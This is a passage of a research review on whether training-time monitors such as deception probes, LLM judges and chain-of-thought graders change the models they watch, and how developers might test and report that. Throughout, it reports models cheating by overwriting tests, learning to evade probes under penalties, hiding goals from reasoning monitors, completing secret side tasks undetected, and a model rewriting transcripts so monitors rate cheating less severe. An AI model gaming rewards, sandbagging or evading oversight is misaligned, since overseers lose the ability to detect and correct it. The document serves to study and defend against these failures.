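Drift also varied by layer. When the general probe read layer 22 of 36, scores fell at layers 18 and 22 but not at layers 9, 27 or 35. Probes at several depths can therefore help a team tell whether a change is limited to some layers or spread across the network.

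### Penalties against screening

Wong and colleagues compared ways of applying a monitor by measuring the average size of its penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Larger relative penalties went with fewer runs that ended in cheating or collapse (a correlation of −0.65) and somewhat more drift (−0.24). Penalties that were too weak or too rare did not prevent cheating at all.

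Very strong penalties could also ruin training. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem. Overall, only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed this way.

Screening removed drift completely when the monitor was a probe. Dropping an answer doesn't train the model away from whatever the probe detected, so the update carries less information about the probe. But models could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening gave no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

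Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as cheating only if it overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Some answers overwrote the tests but contained a correct solution, so they stayed in training and earned full reward. The model was never penalized for overwriting, and overwriting became more common. A more accurate monitor would not have fixed this, because the label's definition of cheating excluded those answers.

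False alarms can also train a model, and this can make the monitor worse at detecting real cheating. In one run, a sensitive probe initially flagged about 60% of answers although the model never cheated. By the end, the penalty on these honest answers had reduced the flags to almost none and had cut the probe's detection rate on recorded examples of cheating from 89% to 48%.

Reward monitors can still work. For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned, using more sensitive monitor thresholds, easier problems, and either screening or a stronger judge. On the medical questions, cheating fell by 22 percentage points with a probe and 23 with a judge, to about the level of models trained with no loophole. On biographies, the new judge cut it by 86 points, but the new probe cut it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of invented material in its test data but only about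 30% of what appeared during training.

Training on easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. On the programming task, all unmonitored runs cheated when trained on hard problems, compared with 60% when trained on easier ones. A team that introduces a monitor and an easier dataset together also needs an unmonitored run on the easier dataset, or it may credit the monitor with the dataset's effect.

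### Scoring answers through a frozen copy

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* gives some of the best evidence that training on internal signals can work. Goodfire wanted Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking each claim with a stronger model and a web search is slow and expensive, so the company trained probes to imitate those checks.

Their method works in four steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
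2. The model reviews each suspect claim and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response, and a further probe on the copy's activations scores the retraction or correction.
4. The program multiplies that score by ratings for clarity and relevance, and uses the result as the reward.

As with the frozen-copy monitor described earlier, the model in training could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote.

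The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same monitoring and in-place corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%. The 10-point figure is therefore the best measure of how training on probe scores changed the model's ordinary answers.

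The model achieved this while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6). In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, another model chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores changed by a point or less, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The reward probes also kept working after training. Using them to choose the best of 32 responses gave about the same success rate whether they read the original model or the trained one. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one seed and tests only how well the probes rank responses. They can rank responses well even if all their scores have shifted.

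Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results. If it consistently marks some kind of false claim as correct, the probes will learn the same error, and the evaluation won't detect it. The researchers audited labels by hand to reduce this risk. A control group rewarded with shuffled probe scores would show how much of the 10-point gain came from the extra training itself.

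Goodfire used a frozen copy of the model and succeeded where some of Wong and colleagues' runs, which read live activations, failed. We can't tell whether the frozen copy made the difference, because the two projects also differed in model, task, probes and training method. Running both approaches on the same task would show whether it did. Wong and colleagues chose live activations because they considered this more realistic for large training runs, and a frozen copy does require storing and running a second model.

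### Using lie detectors only to label preferences

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the detector a less direct role in training. It extends Cundy and Gleave's method to Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. As before, the detector reads only the original model and helps only with labelling. Answers it flags go to a careful labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one who tends to prefer an undetected lie to the truth. The labels are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model.

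With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend held at detection rates of 80% and above even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which had only one run. Retraining the detector on the finished models' activations changed these rates by no more than the variation between seeds. If the models had learned to hide lies from the original detector by changing their activations, the retrained detector should have caught more of them.

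The result is promising because larger reward models might have learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies better. At lower detection rates they did, but larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which compensated. Rejecting every flagged answer also removed the need for the careful labeller, and undetected lies stayed at roughly 10% to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

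False alarms are the main practical problem. A detector trained on a different dataset from the one used for fine-tuning flagged over 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models at a 90% detection rate. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high detection rates. The experiments also covered only lies that a reader could identify from the conversation, and every pair contained one truthful and one deceptive answer, so the data was much tidier than real preference data.

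### Should developers train on internal signals?

The best argument against using interpretability tools in training is that they should be reserved for testing. Once training has selected for a low probe score, a low score might show only that the selection worked. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a related case for the reasoning that models write in words, which they call a promising but possibly fragile safety opportunity. They recommend that developers consider how their training decisions affect it.

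Anthropic follows a version of this policy by treating its outer layer of monitoring as a "test set". When monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that reproduces it, develop a fix against that test, and train on a third set of data. To check the monitors, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of cheating to make the cheating harder to detect. After a single attempt, the monitors still rated every case as severe. After up to ten rounds with feedback from the monitor, they rated about 40% below severe. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistic because it does not train against these monitors, but the result gives some reason to think that doing so would weaken them.

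The best argument for training on internal signals is that developers have no good alternative for some behaviours. Nobody can cheaply check every factual claim in a long answer, and a reward based only on how the answer looks may teach the model to be convincing instead of accurate. Goodfire estimates that probe scores cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with $344,000 for checks by Gemini with web search. Reserving a tool for testing also has little value if the tool is unreliable, and Nanda doubts that current interpretability methods are reliable.

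An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that 10% of models would turn out deceptive, and that a probe not used in training flags 90% of the deceptive models and 10% of the honest ones. Training against the probe reduces the share of deceptive models to 4%, but the probe then flags only 20% of the models that are still deceptive.

| Use of the probe | Deceptive models before testing | Deceptive models among those that pass |
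|---|---|---|
| Kept as a test | 10% | 1.2% |
| Used in training | 4% | 3.6% |

If the team would discard a model that failed the probe's test, it should keep the probe out of training. If it would release the model anyway, or keep adjusting it until it passed, it would do better to train on the probe. The choice depends on how much training damages the probe, whether the team has another reliable test, and whether it would act on a bad result from an expensive run. The team can measure the damage on small models, but such experiments can't show whether it would act on a bad result.

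Wong and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about penalising live activations, while the frozen-copy and labelling studies suggest that less direct uses of probes can be safer. None of these studies tested a frontier model or a behaviour that only the probe could identify, where both the benefit and the danger would be greatest.

### When graders read the reasoning by accident

Developers can also train on a signal by accident. Anthropic tries to keep models' chains of thought out of the reward so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. But in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the code that set the reward access to the reasoning. In some cases that code included preference models, which score answers by how good they seem. The error occurred only in tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface,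 office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have improved the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In a test where models try to complete a secret side task undetected while writing long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to 3.8% in Mythos Preview. The increase can't be attributed to the error, because Mythos Preview was also more capable and at least two of its predecessors had the same error.

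Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood Research worries mainly about process, because developers will depend more and more on tests that training is supposed to leave untouched, and a developer that can't reliably keep one signal out of the reward may be wrong to think it has kept out others.

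The review suggests that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random inputs include no affected episodes is about 0.02%. The same audit would find an error that affects 0.01% of episodes only about 1% of the time.

Redwood Research also proposes a test that works at scale. The team changes only the reasoning in random transcripts and checks whether the reward changes. If the grader's scores vary slightly from run to run, the team can score the unchanged transcripts repeatedly and compare that variation with the variation after changing the reasoning. The test checks directly whether the reasoning affects the reward, so it doesn't depend on a correct description of the training program.

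The same review praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect training on reasoning, scanned its past runs, and found that it had made the same mistake. A developer that reports no such incidents may not have checked for them.

### How a null result can miss an important effect

Redwood Research's review describes two main pieces of evidence from OpenAI that the mistake did little harm. First, graders that saw the models' reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. Second, a score for how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training to check this for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

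Redwood Research accepts that this rules out a large effect, but objects that a very small effect on the grader could still matter because the amount of training is so large. If graders with different prompts disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training answers. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses, 1% of that 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

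The effect could also be limited to something rare. In the review's example, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected answers, and the grader lowers the score only for those. That would be 0.0015% of all answers (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake), or about 150 million tokens on the same guess. Over the run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. An average monitoring score would hardly change, because the rest of the reasoning would be the same.

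Such a model might still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning when it needed to think the plan through. But developers would lose the earlier warning that something was wrong with its goals. Redwood Research thinks this outcome is plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning, and in all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model. Redwood Research finds these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training might change rare admissions of bad goals at a different rate, so Redwood recommends testing those directly.

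A more sensitive comparison of graders would also help. If chance disagreement is 3%, detecting an increase to 4% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 5,300 answers in each group, and detecting an increase to 3.1% takes about 460,000. Redwood Research suggests reporting the average difference in reward between graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. The team could then set an equivalence margin, the largest difference it would treat as negligible. The margin would have to reflect the amount of training, since a difference that is negligible in a small experiment may matter over trillions of tokens.

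Comparing model generations can't isolate the effect of the accidents, because reasoning may become harder to monitor for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Better base models can also do more without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. Redwood Research suspects that ordinary training pressure on models' answers, which can also affect their reasoning, may matter more than the accidents did. To isolate an accident's effect, a developer would need to repeat the affected training stage from the same checkpoint with the reasoning hidden from the grader.

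Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer, without using a monitor or labels. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less useful, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor. The method is designed to make the reasoning match the answer, so a developer would still have to test separately whether it brings back rare admissions that never affected the answer.

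## What developers should show before calling a monitor harmless

Outsiders can't repeat a large training run, so they must rely on what the developer publishes about its monitors. The current rules and company promises described below cover how rigorously developers test their models and how well monitors work, but none requires developers to test whether a monitor changed the model.

### What the EU code requires

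The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most advanced AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign promise to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means a result is accurate in the test setting. A company might show this with large enough samples, controls for confounding variables, or human graders who don't know which condition they are judging. External validity means the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get the same result from the same data, code and conditions. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers practical advice on all three, from designing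 an evaluation to documenting it.

A test of a monitor's effect should meet these standards too, but the code applies them only to evaluations of the model's risks. Its rules on safety measures are more relevant. Companies must report the limitations of each measure, and the code gives the example of training on bad behaviour in a way that makes future cases harder to identify. They must also evaluate whether the measures still work and report changes that affect this, such as the model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

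A company that discovers its deception probe has stopped working should say so. But a probe can keep working and still change the model in other ways, and a company that never compares monitored with unmonitored models may have no evidence of those changes to report.

Outside evaluators might not find the change either. The code gives them access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, but that version usually shares most of its training with the released one. If the monitor ran during the shared training, comparing the two versions won't reveal its effect.

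The code contains something like an equivalence test. A company can skip some duties for a new model if, among other conditions, the model's benchmark scores are no higher than those of a model already judged safe, "within a negligible margin of error". The code does not define the size of that margin. It also relies on capability benchmarks, and scores on these often stay the same when a monitor changes what a model has learned.

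### What companies publish

OpenAI has made the most specific promise. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026), it commits to reporting how well monitors can use its models' reasoning in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, for as long as such monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. It also added these results to the cards of four existing models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning, which does not rule out weak or accidental pressure.

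In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring the model's behaviour during training found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. A clean result is stronger evidence if the monitors had no influence on training. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, also covers cheating during training and how well the model can control its own reasoning.

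A developer can describe a training monitor in detail without telling readers what it changed. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for a similar gap. cheema notes that Anthropic found signs of the model treating a test as a test, and acting on it, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

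### How monitorability evaluations work

Guan and colleagues call a model monitorable if a monitor can predict some property of its behaviour from its reasoning. The reasoning has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it, but the reasoning doesn't have to be complete. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4 is still easy to follow.

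One kind of evaluation changes the prompt in a way that should provoke a behaviour, such as hinting at a wrong answer to see whether the model will give it on purpose. For each problem, OpenAI samples 30 answers without the change and 30 with it, then estimates the effect as

effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of answers that show the behaviour with and without the change. If the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time with the hint and 10% without it, the effect is 0.5. The evaluation then measures how well a monitor detects the behaviour from the reasoning. The basic score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. Catching 90% and clearing 80% gives 0.72, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

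In one large reinforcement learning run, the monitor's score for detecting sandbagging appeared to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, rather than learned to hide it. OpenAI had kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero, and many of those effects were due to chance, so the monitor scored low for missing sandbagging that had not happened.

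Keeping only large effects would not fully solve this, because chance also makes some effects look large. OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. If a behaviour occurs half the time with or without the hint, the old rule would keep about 45% of problems and the new one only 1% or 2%, by a rough calculation. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of problems passed, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps.

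A developer that had added a probe to this run could easily have blamed the probe for the apparent decline. The evaluations measure how monitorable a model is, but they don't identify the cause. To measure a monitor's effect, the developer would have to run the evaluations on models trained with and without it.

### What animal research learned about checklists

The ARRIVE guidelines, a checklist for reporting animal studies, appeared in 2010, and more than a thousand journals endorsed them. But *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of the papers researchers later sampled still left out important information. Only 30–40% reported whether the animals were randomly assigned to groups, about 20% covered blinding, and fewer than 10% justified the number of animals.

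*PLOS ONE* ran a randomised trial in which it asked some authors for a completed checklist but did not verify it. Their papers reported no more than other authors' papers did. Shorter checklists worked much better when editors followed up on them. Percie du Sert and colleagues therefore divided the 21 items into ten essential ones and a recommended set that journals can introduce later.

AI developers could copy this approach with a short list that somebody checks. The European AI Office could do this for companies that have signed the EU code, since it already receives their safety reports. Two of the ARRIVE rules would be especially useful for monitors. One requires researchers who use no control group to explain why, and the other requires them to report every exclusion or state that there were none. A developer could still decide not to train an unmonitored model for comparison, but it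 would have to tell readers why.

### A graded standard

No regulator or developer has adopted the standard proposed below. It would require more evidence for monitors that have more influence over training.

| What the instrument does | What the developer should show | What it can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads and logs activations | An audit of paths to the weights and a bitwise test of the full-size program; an equivalence result if the digits differ | The weights are unchanged in that configuration, or the difference is smaller than a stated margin |
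| Trains a probe behind a stop-gradient | The same, plus separate clipping for the probe and the backbone | The same |
| Adds a loss or steers activations | Comparisons with sham runs, and tests with the instrument removed | The instrument had a particular effect, with stated limits on side effects |
| Affects the reward or selects data | Comparisons with sham runs, measures that training never used, and automatic checks for accidental connections | The behaviour itself improved, and the monitor still works to a stated degree |

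Developers should call an instrument harmless, meaning that it does not affect the model, only if it is one of the first two kinds, because the other two are designed to change the model.

How developers use a monitor can move it to a stricter grade. For example, a probe belongs in the last grade if developers use its scores to choose the final checkpoint, even with a perfect stop-gradient.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. The proposal here would let them train on one signal if they keep others out of training. At least one of the others should be a different kind of test, such as checking claims against documents, because Wong and colleagues found that judges kept out of training could lose accuracy along with the judge used in training.

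Automatic checks matter because Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally trained on reasoning. The developer could keep a list of everything allowed to affect the reward or the choice of data. Whenever the code changed, a program would repeat Redwood Research's test, which alters the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. It would do the same for other forbidden inputs, such as a probe's score, and stop the run if any of them made a difference. This is worth doing even for a probe meant only to observe, since a programming error could connect it to the reward.

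### What the report should contain

The table lists what a developer should report and fills it in for the team's deception probe. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for the deception probe |
|---|---|
| Instrument | A linear probe on layer 40 of an 80-billion-parameter model, trained behind a stop-gradient during reinforcement learning |
| Claim, fixed in advance | In 4-billion-parameter models, the probe changes the rate of lying by less than 1.5 points and the share of problems solved by less than 2 |
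| Paths to the weights | The probe's loss gives every backbone weight a gradient of zero; the probe has its own clipping and random number generator; the batch size is unchanged |
| Bitwise test | Over 300 steps of the full-size program, two unmonitored runs matched but the monitored run differed from the first step; the team traced this to one fused kernel and could not fix it |
| Runs | 30 small models with the probe and 30 without, after a separate pilot of five each |
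| Blinding | The people who identified lies did not know which models had the probe |
| Effect on lying | +0.4 points (90% interval −0.2 to 1.0) |
| Effect on problems solved | −0.3 points (90% interval −1.1 to 0.5) |
| Failures and exclusions | No run collapsed and the team excluded none; the collapse rate with the probe could still be as high as 9.5% |
| Full-size comparison | Short branches from three checkpoints put the effect on lying between −1.7 and 2.2 points |
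| Use of the scores | Nobody saw them until the run ended |
| What would reopen the question | A new compiler, GPU or hook position, or any use of the scores in a decision |

The small-model results support the team's claim, because both intervals fit inside their margins. But they provide little evidence about the rounding mismatch, since the full-size program uses different kernels. The short branches include the mismatch, but three checkpoints aren't enough to rule out an effect of 1.5 points. The team should therefore say that the probe's effect on the 80-billion-parameter model is unresolved. If the differences between branches keep varying as much as they have so far, about seven checkpoints would give the team a good chance of settling the question.

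The last item has a precedent in the EU code, which calls for companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold.

### Can developers afford this?

Exact reproducibility takes a lot of extra computing time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites an early method for making a language model's outputs bitwise identical that reduced throughput by about 61.5%, so the same work took about 2.6 times as long. A later version reduced the overhead to about 34%. Hatta concludes that it would be unrealistic to require most developers to make a trillion-parameter training run fully reproducible.

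The bitwise test takes three short runs. If each lasts 300 steps and the full run lasts 100,000, the test uses 0.9% of the full run's compute, or about 2.3% if deterministic arithmetic makes it 2.6 times slower. Sixty runs of models a twentieth of the full size would use about 15%, if each model trains on data in proportion to its size. That is a lot of money for a frontier developer, but the results can inform several later runs that use the same monitor.

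Hatta suggests two ways to reduce the work. Where exact equality is impractical, a developer can set a "reproducibility budget" by specifying in advance how large a numerical difference is acceptable and which statistical test will check it. Outsiders can also repeat randomly chosen parts of a run. Suppose a deterministic run has 1,000 segments and an auditor repeats 30 of them without the logger. The auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one disturbed segment if the logger disturbed 100 segments, but only a 3% chance if it disturbed one.

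Hatta also acknowledges that expensive requirements could favour the largest companies, and suggests scaling the requirements to the size of the model. Small developers will often use monitors that only read activations, for which the first grade requires little work unless the digits differ.

### Will small models predict large ones?

Nobody knows how well a monitor's effects in small models predict its effects in large ones. Developers therefore have good reason to limit their claims to the sizes they tested, as the invented report does, and to add short full-size branches. They have less reason to skip the small runs, which can still reveal harm before they commit to an expensive one. If a penalty makes small models evade the probe, the developer should have a strong argument before using that penalty on a large model.

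The developer runs the path audit and the bitwise test on the full-size program, so the results don't have to be extrapolated from small models. If a monitor only reads activations, a match in the bitwise test can be enough to show that it is harmless, and no small-model experiments are needed.

### Will testing delay useful monitoring?

A developer that has to finish sixty training runs before switching on a probe may decide not to use one. The proposal should therefore allow a read-only monitor to start as soon as it passes the path audit, while the other tests continue. The EU code similarly allows a company acting in good faith to release a model with an interim safety report and submit the full one up to 15 business days later.

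A developer can start running a shadow monitor immediately, as long as nobody acts on its readings. The developer will learn of problems later than with a live monitor, but can use the shadow monitor while testing the live one.

The delay is easier to justify for monitors that affect the reward. Once a model has learned to evade a probe, removing the penalty may not restore the probe's accuracy, and the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint. During the delay, the developer can use a shadow monitor.

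### Does a beneficial change need defending?

Making a model more honest is a good change, but a developer who says a probe has done this needs to show it on a measure kept out of training.

Changes that improve a model can also have side effects. Steering with an "evil" vector prevented misalignment in some models but stopped another from learning mathematics. Drug companies report side effects even when a drug works, and doctors use them to decide who should take it. Other developers would need to know a monitor's side effects to decide whether to copy it.

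### A disturbing monitor or none

Monitors find real problems. While training a frontier reasoning model, OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the model's thoughts, actions and answers, and GPT-4o was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat on programming tests. Without a monitor, a developer might have kept rewarding that cheating for the rest of the run.

How much disturbance is worth accepting depends on how many failures the monitor prevents. Suppose that 10% of unmonitored runs produce a model with a dangerous habit that nobody notices, and that a monitor would let the developer catch and fix 80% of these cases, leaving 2%. If the monitor causes a hidden failure in another x% of runs, using it is still safer as long as x is below 8. The invented team's 30 runs without a collapse aren't quite enough to show this for collapses, because they leave open a rate of up to 9.5%, so the team would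 need 36 such runs.

Hidden failures are also harder to count than collapses. They may be worse than the failures a monitor prevents, because the developer trusts a model that has passed its checks. If they are four times as bad, x has to be below 2, and showing that would take 149 runs without a failure.

Few developers will train 149 models to test one probe, so most will have to judge a monitor partly by how it works. A well-isolated probe that only reads activations gives the model no signal about how to evade it, so the probe is unlikely to cause a hidden failure. The developer should usually switch it on and finish the tests during the run. A penalty based on the live model's activations does give such a signal, and Wong and colleagues have seen models trained with such a penalty learn to evade probes. A developer who plans to use one should test it first, and should use the probe only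 to observe until the results are in.
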